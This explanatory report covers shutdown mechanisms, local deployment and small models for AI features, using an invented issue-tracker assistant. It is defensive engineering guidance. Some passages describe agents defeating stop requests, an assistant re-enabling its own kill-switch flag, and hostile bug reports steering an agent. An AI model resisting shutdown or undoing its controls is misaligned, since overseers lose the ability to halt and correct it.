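# Kill switches, local deployment and small task-specific models as alternatives to large AI systems in software projects

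## Three ways to keep AI features in software under control

Software teams that add artificial intelligence to a product seldom build their own model. Usually their program sends text over the network to a large general-purpose model, which a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers, and uses the reply. This is quick to set up, but it makes part of the product depend on another company's servers, and it often uses a very capable model for a small task.

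A team that dislikes either consequence has three main remedies. It can build a kill switch, which is a mechanism that stops the AI part of the software. It can run a model on hardware that it or its users control. Or it can replace the large model with a small one made for a single task. A team may combine these remedies, though running a model locally partly conflicts with being able to stop it centrally.

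### How AI enters a software project

The model at the other end of the network is usually a large language model, which is trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Inference means running a trained model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and suppliers bill by the token. A hosted large model is a general-purpose model that a supplier runs on its servers. Customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another.

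*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for researchers who label texts, describes hosted APIs as the easiest way in for many of them, since they need little code and no graphics processors of one's own. Programmers seem to agree. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the yearly statistics of the largest code-hosting site, counted more than 1.1 million public repositories that use a software kit for connecting to language models, and 693,867 of those were less than a year old. (A kit in a repository does not prove that anybody runs the product.)

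In the simplest case, a program uses a model to produce one answer, such as a summary of a report, and a person or ordinary code decides what to do with it. An agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use, and agents, which plan and act without continuous human intervention. A mistake by an agent can delete a file rather than just produce a bad paragraph.

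AI agents started over 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026).

### An assistant for an issue tracker

Users of a program report bugs and request features in its issue tracker. Somebody has to triage these reports, which means reading and labeling each one, asking for missing details, and closing it if an older report covers the same fault. Suppose a team gives this work to an AI assistant that labels bug reports, drafts replies and can close duplicates.

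The example is invented, but it closely resembles real practice. Argo CD's *GitHub Agentics Workflows* describes how the maintainers of this software deployment tool use a workflow to comment on new issues, label them and close duplicates. They took it from a ready-made set that works with a feature GitHub (2026) opened to public preview in June. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026), a summary of a GitHub post, reports that maintainers have turned to AI for triage, duplicate detection and labelling, partly to defend against large numbers of low-quality machine-written reports.

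GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) prints one such agent's short configuration in full. A run starts when somebody opens or reopens an issue and can last at most five minutes. The agent can read issues but cannot change them directly. Its output goes through a separate step that accepts only comments and seven labels, from "bug" to "good-first-issue". A similar example in GitHub's *IssueOps* allows at most two comments per run. Closing duplicates is riskier, and a sample configuration from the consultancy SSW allows only one closure per run.

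### What "controllable" and "proportionate" mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. This definition is sound but too broad to test a design against, so three narrower questions are more useful: who can stop the system, how fast they can stop it, and what remains running or unfinished afterwards.

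If the assistant starts closing genuine bug reports as duplicates late on a Saturday, a maintainer with the right permissions can disable the workflow, or the supplier can stop serving the assistant. The users whose reports are being closed can do neither. If the only maintainer with permissions is asleep, the team can't stop the assistant until morning.

The five-minute limit ends each run and restricts the damage it can do, but the assistant keeps going because every new report starts another run. How fast the stop takes effect is therefore less clear than the limit suggests.

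Stopping the assistant also leaves problems to clean up. Runs that began before the stop may still finish, and a report may be left with a label but no reply. Wrongly closed reports stay closed until somebody reopens them, and nobody can recall the e-mails that told users about the closures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to class an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is useful even for an assistant this modest. A maintainer can correct a wrong label with a click, but a user whose report of a real security hole was automatically dismissed may not write again.

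A proportionate system has no more capability, access, data or energy than its task needs. Engineers have best worked out how to limit access. They call the principle least privilege, and it means each component gets only the permissions its job requires. Argo CD's maintainers applied it when they disabled a companion clean-up workflow that required permission to write to the project's content and pull requests. They are keeping the workflow off while discussion of narrower permissions continues.

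According to GitHub, these workflows run on coding agents such as Copilot CLI, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, which can write whole programs. That seems like much more capability than choosing among seven labels requires. GitHub Next's agent also searches the code and suggests how to tackle each issue, which is much harder than labelling and may justify a large model. Labelling alone probably does not, though only a test on the project's own reports could settle that.

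Sometimes the proportionate choice is to use no AI. The six agencies recommend considering the full range of solutions for a repetitive task, including abolishing it. A form on which the reporter ticks "bug" or "question" would do part of the assistant's labelling without a model.

### What each option would change in the assistant

A kill switch is a control that stops an AI feature or agent quickly, without relying on the model to stop itself. In the assistant, it could be a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off while the software runs, without a new release. The program would check the flag before each call to the model and again before it applies a label, posts a reply or closes a report. A circuit breaker cuts off calls automatically once errors, spending or actions pass a set limit, such as ten closures in an hour, so it works even when no maintainer is available.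 The team must also choose a fallback, which is what the software does while the AI part is off. Here, new reports can wait for a maintainer.

The condition about cooperation matters because people use "kill switch" more loosely. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines an AI kill switch as something that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. It distinguishes internal switches, which modify the agent, from external ones, which act only through what the agent takes in, such as a web page. The external switches it tests are pieces of text, and whether they work depends on how the model responds. They therefore belong with stop requests, which are messages that ask the model to stop and that it may not follow.

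*The Law of Stop* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for distrusting such requests. A system that pursues goals can in principle model its own off switch and act to defeat it, since staying on helps with almost any goal. An issue-tracker assistant may also fail to stop for simpler reasons, such as the message arriving after the closing command has gone out or the model misreading it. A flag that blocks the closing command covers all these cases, provided that the agent cannot change the flag.

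A kill switch has no effect while the assistant is on, so it does not improve duplicate detection or keep bug reports off the supplier's servers. A manual switch is also useless until somebody notices a problem.

Local deployment means running the model on hardware that the user or organisation controls, from a phone to a company server. It normally requires an open-weight model, whose weights others can download and run. Quantization makes this easier by storing the weights with fewer bits, though the model loses some accuracy. Ten billion weights take up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 5 gigabytes at four.

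Switching between a hosted model and a local one can require only a tiny change to the code. *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* (2026) presents a program for particle physicists that works with a model on the same machine, on a server the user manages, or behind a commercial API. The user can switch between them without changing the program's main code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared a hosted model with two local ones and found that changing models meant changing the address to which requests are sent. Different models may still give different answers.

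With a local model, the text of bug reports can stay on the team's hardware, which helps when users paste in logs that contain customer names. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns researchers that sending personal data to a hosted API requires study participants' consent, even if the supplier claims not to store the data. A supplier also can't retire or alter a model that the team runs itself. But the assistant keeps the same permissions in the tracker, so it can still close the wrong report.

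The team also has to secure the server. *OllamaDrama* (2026) measures attacks on exposed servers of this kind, which often run Ollama, a popular program for serving models locally. Ollama's interface accepts commands to copy and delete models as well as questions, so if a server is left open to the internet, strangers may be able to copy or delete its models as well as use them for free.

Software that uses Ollama does not necessarily run its model locally, because Ollama can also pass requests to models in the cloud. Many companies also sell open-weight models as hosted services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured that market in late 2025 and found that speed, the length of text accepted and the handling of errors varied materially between services, while listed prices varied less. A team that rents an open-weight model this way can change suppliers more easily,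 but a supplier can still cut off its access.

The remaining option is a small task-specific model, which has at most about ten billion parameters, often far fewer, and is chosen or trained for one narrow job. For the assistant, the team could fine-tune an existing small model by training it further on old reports that maintainers labelled by hand. If there are too few of those, distillation is an alternative, in which a large model labels the reports and the small model trains on its outputs. The team could also keep both models and use routing, which sends each request to the small or the large one according to how hard it appears. Labelling requests would mostly go to the small model and difficult replies to the large one.

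A small task-specific model keeps the AI feature in proportion to its task, especially in capability and energy use. It can also help with control, because a model that can only output one of seven labels cannot post an insulting reply, whatever text a hostile bug report contains. It can still choose the wrong label, and may do so more often on unusual reports. It also needs retraining when the team changes its labels, and it still needs a kill switch.

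Using a small model and running a model locally are separate choices, although people often confuse them. The two local models in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* have 14 and 30 billion parameters, so both are above the ten-billion cutoff for small models. A supplier can also host a tiny model.

### Local deployment against central stopping

When a team deploys a model locally, the supplier can no longer withdraw it, which for many teams is the whole appeal. However, the supplier can also no longer patch the model or stop it. The team cannot keep those protections while removing the supplier's power to withdraw the model, because they all depend on the supplier controlling the machines where the model runs.

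Suppose somebody discovers that a certain phrase in a bug report makes the model close every issue it can reach. A supplier that hosts the model can fix this for every customer by changing the model or filtering the phrase. A developer that has released the weights can only publish a better version and hope that people install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one monitors them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that such models come with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders, which makes misuse a shared international concern.

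These warnings mainly concern powerful models in malicious hands and don't fully apply to a bug-report labeller. *Beyond the Binary* itself objects to treating open-weight models as one category, and points out that even the ten most downloaded differ substantially in capability and risk. But developers using a labeller still face the ordinary engineering problem of reaching every copy, and how hard that is depends on where the model runs.

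| Where the assistant's model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | The team, through its flag; the supplier, by refusing requests | From the next call | Labels, replies and closures already made |
| The team's own server | The team | From the next call, if someone can reach the controls | The same, plus any copies of the weights |
| Each user's machine | That user; the team only if the installed program checks a remote flag | At the next check or update, and never on a machine that stays offline | Old versions that nobody updates |

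The conflict matters most in the last row. A team that ships the assistant inside a desktop program can have each copy check with a central server whether it may run, but this restores some of the remote dependence that local deployment was meant to remove. The flag also controls only the team's own program, so other software can still load the same weights from the same disk. For an issue tracker, a single server under the team's control looks like the better compromise. The team loses the supplier's repairs but can still switch the assistant off in one place.

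### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments can isolate a cause. For example, a researcher can give the same agent the same task with and without a stop message and count how often it halts. It is harder to say whether the result holds outside the experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents may behave differently during evaluations.

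Measurements of speed, memory or energy are more reliable but narrower, because each applies to one model on one machine at one time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* reaches a similar conclusion about hosted services, where each figure applies to a particular combination of provider, model, task and date.

Incident reports, including those on the agent failures of 2025 and 2026, show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory and often give the order of events. They don't give a failure rate, because people don't report the cases where an agent stopped when told. Some come from the company whose system failed, so it is worth looking for a second account.

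Public code and shipped features, such as the off switch in the Firefox browser, show what developers built. They give little evidence of whether people use a control or whether it would work in an emergency. Surveys can capture plans and opinions that don't appear in code, but a manager who answers that the company could shut down its AI agents within a minute may never have tried.

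## How a shutdown mechanism is built

A team can stop an AI assistant at several points between the event that starts it and the change it makes. The team can turn off the feature, refuse new jobs, block some or all of the assistant's tools, revoke its credentials, end its process or cut its network connection. No single control stops everything, and most have side effects, so a serious shutdown mechanism usually combines several.

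Advice on building a shutdown mechanism comes mainly from engineering documents, such as cloud companies' design guides and machine safety standards. These record what experienced engineers do and recommend, but they do not measure how much damage a control prevents. Most of them concern websites or factory machines, so applying them to an AI agent relies on analogy.

Suppose the issue-tracker assistant normally closes a few duplicate reports an hour. One evening, a fault makes it reprocess several thousand old reports, and it starts closing genuine ones at 20 a minute.

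### Six places to stop the assistant

The mildest control is the feature flag. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes long-lived flags that work as "Kill Switches", which operators use to turn off non-essential parts of a website when it is under heavy load. Operators have to be able to change these flags very quickly, so a flag that needs a new software release is of little use. Once the assistant's flag is off, no new runs start, and the rest of the tracker works as before.

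The flag can fail to stop an agent, depending on where the program checks it. *Feature Flag*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises developers to test a flag only at the entry points to a feature, not on every path through the code. This is good advice for hiding an unfinished feature, but it is not enough for stopping an agent, because a run that has already passed the entry point will go on closing reports until it finishes. A second check just before each write catches such a run, but only if the program fetches the flag's current value, and many programs keep a copy that they refresh only occasionally.

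If the assistant takes its work from a queue, the team can also stop the queue from handing out jobs. This stops new jobs from every source, including a forgotten nightly schedule whose code never checks the flag. Jobs already running continue, for up to five minutes under GitHub Next's configured time limit, and new bug reports pile up. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, suggests recording refused requests in a journal and replaying them when service returns. This works well after an outage, but after a malfunction the team should keep the incoming bug reports and discard any commands the assistant itself has queued. Otherwise the replay will close the remaining reports.

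Blocking the assistant's tools is more precise. If the assistant's output passes through a separate step, as in GitHub Next's example, the team can remove closing reports from the list of permitted actions but still allow labelling, or it can block all writes and leave the assistant with read access only. Either change takes effect in the middle of a run. However, the assistant keeps using tokens and sending the text of bug reports to the model's supplier. A block can also leave an action half done. If the assistant comments that it is closing a report as a duplicate and the separate step then refuses the closure, the comment is wrong and confuses the user. An assistant that receives an error may also retry or use another tool that has the same effect.

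Developers have lacked a standard place to put such a gate. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification runtime governance* describes controls scattered across prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines, and proposes a common format for them. OWASP, a software security organisation, has a separate project with a similar aim and the same initials. Its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are points in an agent platform where outside rules can act on what the agent is doing. OWASP (2026) announced in September that its generative AI project had received the standard as a donation. Hooks work only if the agent platform is working properly, so a gate in front of the tracker is still useful.

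If the gate fails, the team can revoke the assistant's credentials. The tracker accepts the assistant's commands because each one carries an access key, a secret string that identifies the sender. Revoking the key blocks new commands from every program that uses it, including forgotten copies. It does not affect commands the tracker has already accepted, or a spare key that someone created for testing.

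Revocation can also be slow. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, explains that AWS sends keys to customers' servers in advance. These keys stay valid for many hours so that programs keep working if the delivery system fails. If a team only stopped delivering such keys, an agent could keep its access for hours. To stop it sooner, the team would have to make the receiving service reject keys that are still valid.

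If the assistant works through a maintainer's personal account, revoking its access also locks out that maintainer, who may be the person trying to repair the damage. Giving the assistant its own account avoids this and makes its actions easy to find in the tracker's history.

Ending the assistant's process stops it from calling the model or spending money. But server software often restarts crashed programs automatically, and it will usually restart a deliberately killed one too unless somebody turns that feature off. Other copies may be running on other machines, and anything the assistant has already scheduled elsewhere will still run. The program also loses whatever it held in memory, including its place in an unfinished task. A log on another machine that records each action before the assistant attempts it preserves at least its place in the task.

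Cutting the network stops the process from reaching the tracker, a hosted model or other agents, but the process may keep running. It can still damage the machine it runs on, and if the model is on the same machine, it can keep planning and acting there. The cut may also disconnect the maintainers, the log and the flag, so a firewall rule that blocks everything except the log and the control connection is usually better.

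TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a "hard stop" that closes network connections, ends processes and revokes keys at the same time, and recommends narrower measures for smaller faults. Matching the response to the fault seems right for ordinary malfunctions. But if an attacker is steering the agent through a hostile bug report, revoking the keys first is safer, because a gradual response gives the attacker time.

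### A switch the agent cannot reach

None of these controls is reliable if the agent can undo it. A prompt instruction to stop whenever a maintainer asks is only a request, which the model may not follow. TechTarget recommends keeping the switch outside the model's reasoning loop because, it argues, an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so. The recommendation holds even if the model misreads only one stop message in a hundred, since a team often wants to stop an agent because it has begun to misread things.

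Keeping the switch out of the prompt does not help if the assistant has permission to change it. Some teams store an assistant's configuration in the same repository as the product's code. An assistant with write access to that repository could turn its own flag back on, even without any wish to survive. It might do so to fix a test that fails because the feature is off, or because an attacker requested the change in a bug report. The flag, the gate, the keys and the restart settings should therefore be under an account that the assistant can't use and that at least two people can.

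Ordinary automation can also undo a stop. According to the European Commission's guide to EU machinery law, a machine's stop control must have priority over its start controls, so that one operator's start command cannot override another operator's stop. Software can easily break this rule, for example when a maintainer turns the assistant off and an automatic release then installs a configuration that turns it back on.

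### Circuit breakers, caps and permissions that expire

A circuit breaker works without a maintainer, but the usual design deals with a different problem from the assistant's.

Microsoft's guide describes three states, named after those of electrical circuits. In the closed state, calls pass through while the breaker counts recent failures. If the count exceeds a threshold within a set period, the breaker enters the open state and immediately rejects every call. When a timer runs out, the breaker enters the half-open state and lets a limited number of trial calls through. If they all succeed, the breaker closes. If any fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

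This design keeps a program from repeatedly calling a broken service and gives the service time to recover. However, if the assistant wrongly closes bug reports, an ordinary breaker would count every closure as a success, because the tracker received a valid command and carried it out.

Even real failures may not trip the breaker. Microsoft (2025) lists the default settings of a breaker for programs on its .NET platform. It opens for five seconds if 10% of calls fail, but only when the program has made at least 100 calls within 30 seconds. At 20 actions a minute, the assistant makes ten calls in that time, so the breaker would stay closed even if all ten failed. These defaults suit a busy website but give an agent almost no protection.

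A breaker for an agent has to count something else. Users' disputes over closures are a good sign of error, but they arrive late because people have to read their e-mail first. The number of closures in the past hour is available immediately but doesn't measure whether they were correct. A team can use both, with a tight limit on disputed closures and a looser one on the total.

Automatic recovery is riskier after a malfunction than after an outage, because each trial call may close another genuine report. Microsoft advises letting administrators force a breaker open manually, as does AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern*. *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for the .NET library Polly, describes a fourth state called "isolated", in which the breaker stays open until somebody closes it manually. This is probably the right state for an agent that has malfunctioned. The team could then move to a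 cautious version of half-open, in which the assistant handles three reports and a maintainer approves each proposed closure.

Caps on spending and actions are simpler, because the program only has to keep a running total. TechTarget recommends limits on tokens, calls and spending to contain costs and stop runaway loops. A spending cap catches an assistant that keeps rereading the same report without changing anything, which a cap on closures would miss. The cap on closures is needed for mistakes that cost little but are repeated quickly. Both caps must count across all runs, because a limit on each run, such as SSW's limit of one closure, can still allow 20 closures a minute if a fault starts 20 runs a minute.

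The remaining danger is that the stop command gets lost. If the program can't reach the flag service and treats the flag as on by default, the assistant keeps running. TechTarget suggests that an agent should switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controls. A time-limited permission achieves this without relying on the agent. The control service gives the assistant write access for, say, two minutes and renews it while all is well. A maintainer can stop the assistant by ending the renewals, which also end if the control service crashes. The tracker, or the gate in front of it, has to check the expiry time because a faulty agent might not.

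Short permissions make the system less reliable. AWS lets its keys last for many hours so that customers' programs can keep running when the delivery of new keys fails. With a two-minute permission, nearly every fault in the control service that lasts more than two minutes stops the system. This hardly matters for a bug-report assistant, because the reports can wait. A team whose agent keeps an essential service running would need longer permissions, and would have to accept that a guaranteed stop takes longer.

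### How many actions a delay allows

A simple formula gives the number of actions an agent takes before it stops:

actions = rate × (detection + decision + propagation) + actions in flight

Detection is the time until somebody notices the problem. Decision is the time that person needs to decide to stop the agent, which may include finding a colleague with the authority to do so. Propagation is the time between pressing the switch and the agent losing the ability to start new actions. Actions in flight are those the agent has already sent and nobody can call back.

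Suppose the assistant closes 20 reports a minute. A maintainer notices the wrong closures after four minutes and takes three more to decide, and the flag takes one minute to reach the running program. If five closures are already under way at that point and still finish, the assistant closes 20 × (4 + 3 + 1) + 5 = 165 reports. The table shows how this total changes when one value changes at a time.

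| Change to the example | Detection, decision and propagation (minutes) | Closures before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 + 1 | 165 |
| The flag takes effect at once | 4 + 3 + 0 | 145 |
| The maintainer on duty may stop the assistant without asking anyone | 4 + 1 + 1 | 125 |
| An alert goes off after one minute | 1 + 3 + 1 | 105 |
| The stop command is lost, but a two-minute permission lapses | 4 + 3 + up to 2 | Up to 185 |
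| The program stops automatically after 30 closures | None | At most 35 |

In this example, a perfect connection would prevent only 20 of the 165 closures. A faster agent would not change that proportion, because its rate multiplies all three delays equally. When people do the detecting and deciding, a better alert or clearer authority to press the button usually helps more than faster propagation. TechTarget says a kill switch must work in fractions of a second because agents act at computer speed, but propagation speed matters most when software detects the problem and decides to stop the agent.

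The cap works so well because nobody has to notice a problem or decide to act. The assistant reaches 30 closures in 90 seconds, long before the maintainer notices anything. The figure of 35 applies if the program counts closures when the tracker confirms them, because five more may already have been sent when the count reaches 30. If the program counts each closure before sending it, the maximum is 30.

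The difference is much larger at night. If the fault begins at midnight and nobody looks until eight, the formula still gives 35 closures with the cap, but more than 9,600 without it, although the assistant would probably run out of reports before reaching that number.

The formula is limited because it assumes a steady rate and counts correct closures along with wrong ones. Even if only 33 of the 165 closures are wrong, somebody has to check all 165 to find them. A cap also interrupts legitimate bulk work. If the team wanted the assistant to clear a backlog of 3,000 real duplicates, a cap of 30 would stop it 100 times, and someone might raise the cap to 3,000 and forget to lower it. It would be wiser to grant an exception that expires when the backlog is cleared.

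### Immediate and controlled stops

The aim so far has been to stop the assistant as soon as possible, but engineers who design factory machines have long known that the fastest stop is not always the safest. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop, summarised in Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, and the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked to a standstill, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

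An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the machine's designer chooses between them after assessing the risks, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL that restates the standard. The power can stay on during an ordinary pause. However, a fault in the control system could restart the machine while the power is on, so the control system has to monitor the stop, according to the European Commission's guide.

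The same guide gives cases where cutting all power would do harm. Some machines need power after they have stopped, for example to prevent parts from falling. Cooling systems and dust extractors may have to keep running.

Software has rough equivalents of the three stop categories. Killing the assistant's process and revoking its key without warning resembles a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the assistant would accept no new jobs and would finish or reverse its current action before its key was revoked and its process ended. Turning off the flag while the program waits with a valid key resembles a category 2 stop. This only pauses the assistant, and one faulty restart could end the pause.

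An immediate cut can do more harm than a controlled halt, depending on what the agent is doing. An agent that has taken money from one account and not yet credited another, or has converted half of a database to a new format, may do more damage if it stops there. An immediate cut is fine for the bug-report assistant, which risks only closing a report without an explanation. A controlled halt still needs a deadline of perhaps ten seconds, after which the team cuts access anyway. Ordinary code should do the clean-up, because the model may be the part that has gone wrong.

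ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, adds rules for the emergency stop itself. A single human action must trigger it. It must override all other functions without impairing other protections, such as fire suppression. It must stay in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. These rules carry over well to software, where the log and the backups are among the protections that should survive the stop. A server that reboots with the assistant switched on breaks the reset rule.

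ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This may be the most useful rule for software teams. In the arithmetic above, the maintainer spends three minutes deciding, probably because nobody is sure what else will break. A team can shorten that time without writing any code by working out beforehand what a shutdown will break and telling the people on duty that they will not be blamed for a false alarm.

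On linked machines, according to the Commission's guide, a stop control must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous on its own, and the limits of each stop zone must be clear. AI agents also increasingly pass work to each other, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists cascading failures among the ten main risks. If a second agent writes code for every report that the assistant labels "bug", it will keep working on reports that were already mislabelled after the assistant is stopped. A written list of what each switch covers would at least warn the maintainer about this.

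The analogy with a machine is limited because a machine stands in one place and is usually safe when still, whereas copies of an agent can run in many places and other software may rely on their output. According to TechTarget, there is no overarching design standard for AI kill switches. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and never replaces them. For the assistant, the better safeguard is to withhold permission to close reports until people have some reason to trust it.

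### Actions in flight and how to repair them

A machine may keep moving after its power is off, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns people to stay out of its working area while it coasts to a stop. Software commands can also take effect after a shutdown, which is harder to see. If the assistant sends a command to close a report and the team cuts its connection before the reply arrives, the tracker may have closed the report, may be about to close it, or may never have received the command. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* calls this a basic difficulty of programs that work over a network: "it's impossible always to know whether something failed".

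The clean-up is easier if the team can safely send the command again. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the label "bug" is idempotent, but posting a comment isn't, because repeating it leaves the user with two comments.

A unique request identifier can make such an operation safe to repeat. *Key Insights from Amazon Builder Library* (Gulati, 2021) summarises how Amazon does this. The caller attaches an identifier to the request, and the service stores it with the request's details. If the same request arrives again, the service does not repeat the work. If a request reuses an identifier with different details, the service returns an error. The service must record the identifier and do the work in a single all-or-nothing step. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave completed work without a record, or a record of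 work that never happened.

If the tracker does not accept such identifiers, the team can put a unique reference in each comment and search for it before posting again. This is less reliable, because a delayed comment could still arrive just after the search.

Wrong actions that did go through need compensating actions, which are new actions that offset them. The team reopens the closed reports, removes the labels and posts an apology. This doesn't restore the earlier state, because users have already read the e-mails and some may have gone elsewhere. TechTarget recommends rollback, the return of files or a database to a known safe state, but restoring Friday's copy of the tracker would also delete every genuine report that arrived since. Reversing only the assistant's own actions takes more work but keeps those reports.

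Even then, the repair script should skip any report that a person has touched since the closure, because a maintainer may have looked at one of the 165 reports and agreed that it was a duplicate. The script will also make 165 changes and may send 165 more e-mails, so it needs a cap and a trial on a few reports, like the assistant whose work it is correcting.

### Working without the assistant

While the assistant is off, new reports have to be handled another way. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines a fallback narrowly, as a different mechanism that achieves the same result, and reports that Amazon almost never uses one.

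The article's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products. The web servers read these from caches, which stored recent answers to reduce the load on the main database. If a cache failed, the servers queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback to the database, the cache failure would only have removed the shipping speeds from the website.

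The article concludes from this that fallbacks rarely run, so faults in them stay hidden for months or years. They are also hard to test, because a test seldom reproduces the conditions of a real failure, and they can suddenly shift load onto a system that can't handle it. One engineer's account of one company's failures doesn't show how often fallbacks fail, since people rarely write about the ones that work. But the article's explanation of why they fail is convincing, and it applies to AI features.

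An obvious fallback for the assistant is a second model from another supplier. This may work during an outage at the first supplier, provided that its other customers do not all switch to the same alternative. If the team stopped the assistant because a hostile bug report had manipulated its output, the same text may well work on the second model.

It is safer to let new reports wait. In Microsoft's example of a breaker protecting a database, the website shows stored or default answers while the breaker is open, with a notice that some data is temporarily unavailable. The tracker could similarly show a notice that replies will take longer, and a checkbox for marking security problems so that maintainers can read those reports first.

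This fallback can fail as well, because maintainers who have not sorted reports by hand for a year will be slow at it. If a service must have a fallback, Amazon's article recommends using it in production as often as possible, so that it becomes as dependable as the normal method. The team could send one report in 20, chosen at random, to a maintainer even when the assistant is working well. The maintainers would stay in practice, and the team could keep checking the assistant's labels against theirs.

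### Stop drills

A switch that nobody has pressed may have the same hidden faults as an unused fallback. Automated tests can catch some of these faults, but they can't check whether a tired maintainer can find the switch. Hodgson recommends running a program's tests with a flag both on and off, which would show, for instance, that the tracker crashes when a report has no label.

A team needs to practise using its shutdown mechanism in drills. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdowns under different failure scenarios to measure the response time and check that the keys no longer work and the agent can't ignore the signal. Regular use has a similar effect. Hodgson worked with an online retailer that turned off many non-critical features just before high-demand product launches, so its operators presumably knew well what their switches did.

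Maintainers could first run a drill for the assistant on a copy of the tracker with invented reports. One maintainer makes the assistant close reports wrongly and starts a timer. Another, who knows only that a drill will take place that week, has to notice the errors, decide to stop the assistant and press the switch. The times they record can replace the guesses of four, three and one minutes in the formula, and counting the closures after the switch is pressed shows how many were already under way.

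The team should test each layer separately, because a working flag can hide the fact that nobody can revoke the key. It should then restart the server to see whether the assistant stays off, and reset the switch to check that the assistant still waits for a separate command to start. Some of these faults appear only in the real system, where the keys, permissions and automatic releases differ from those in the test copy. Briefly stopping the live assistant at a quiet hour will reveal more of them, but will leave about an hour of bug reports unlabelled.

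## What laws and official guidance ask for

Engineers recommend most of the stop controls described so far, but the law rarely requires them. The European Union's binding rule on stopping AI systems covers only uses it classes as high-risk and does not apply until December 2027. The US Congress is considering a bill that would require the largest AI companies to keep an off switch. Most other official texts are advice, which the maintainer of an ordinary issue tracker can legally ignore, though doing so may be unwise.

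### The EU's stop function for high-risk systems

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. An assistant that labels bug reports is in neither group, but it would probably count as high-risk if its developers adapted it to rank job applicants.

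The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the EU AI Act's text on human oversight as of July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting its output too much, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

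The safe state is the harder part to design. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, illustrates its non-binding guide to Article 14 with a smart insulin pump and a system that grants public aid automatically. For the pump, a safe state might be a preset dose, because cutting off all insulin could also hurt the patient. For the aid system, it might mean returning unfinished applications to a human caseworker so that no claims are lost.

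The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who puts the system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A small company that sells an applicant-ranking tool would normally be its provider even if OpenAI runs the underlying model, so the company could not simply leave the stop function to OpenAI.

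Article 14 is clear about who must be able to stop a system, but it sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't specify that the control must work even if the model fails to act on a stop request. A button that only sends the model such a request might therefore look compliant, although a regulator could reasonably object that nobody effectively oversees a system that can keep running after the button is pressed. The whole list of abilities also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how elaborate the control has to be.

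A European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, could settle some of this. According to AESIA, it covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still in development in December 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble cites late standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports.

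The same regulation clarifies that AI does not perform a safety function if it only assists users or makes a product more convenient or efficient. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the regulation also stops the full high-risk rules from applying directly to factory machines, but the Commission must write the same requirements into machinery law.

### The proposed American kill switch

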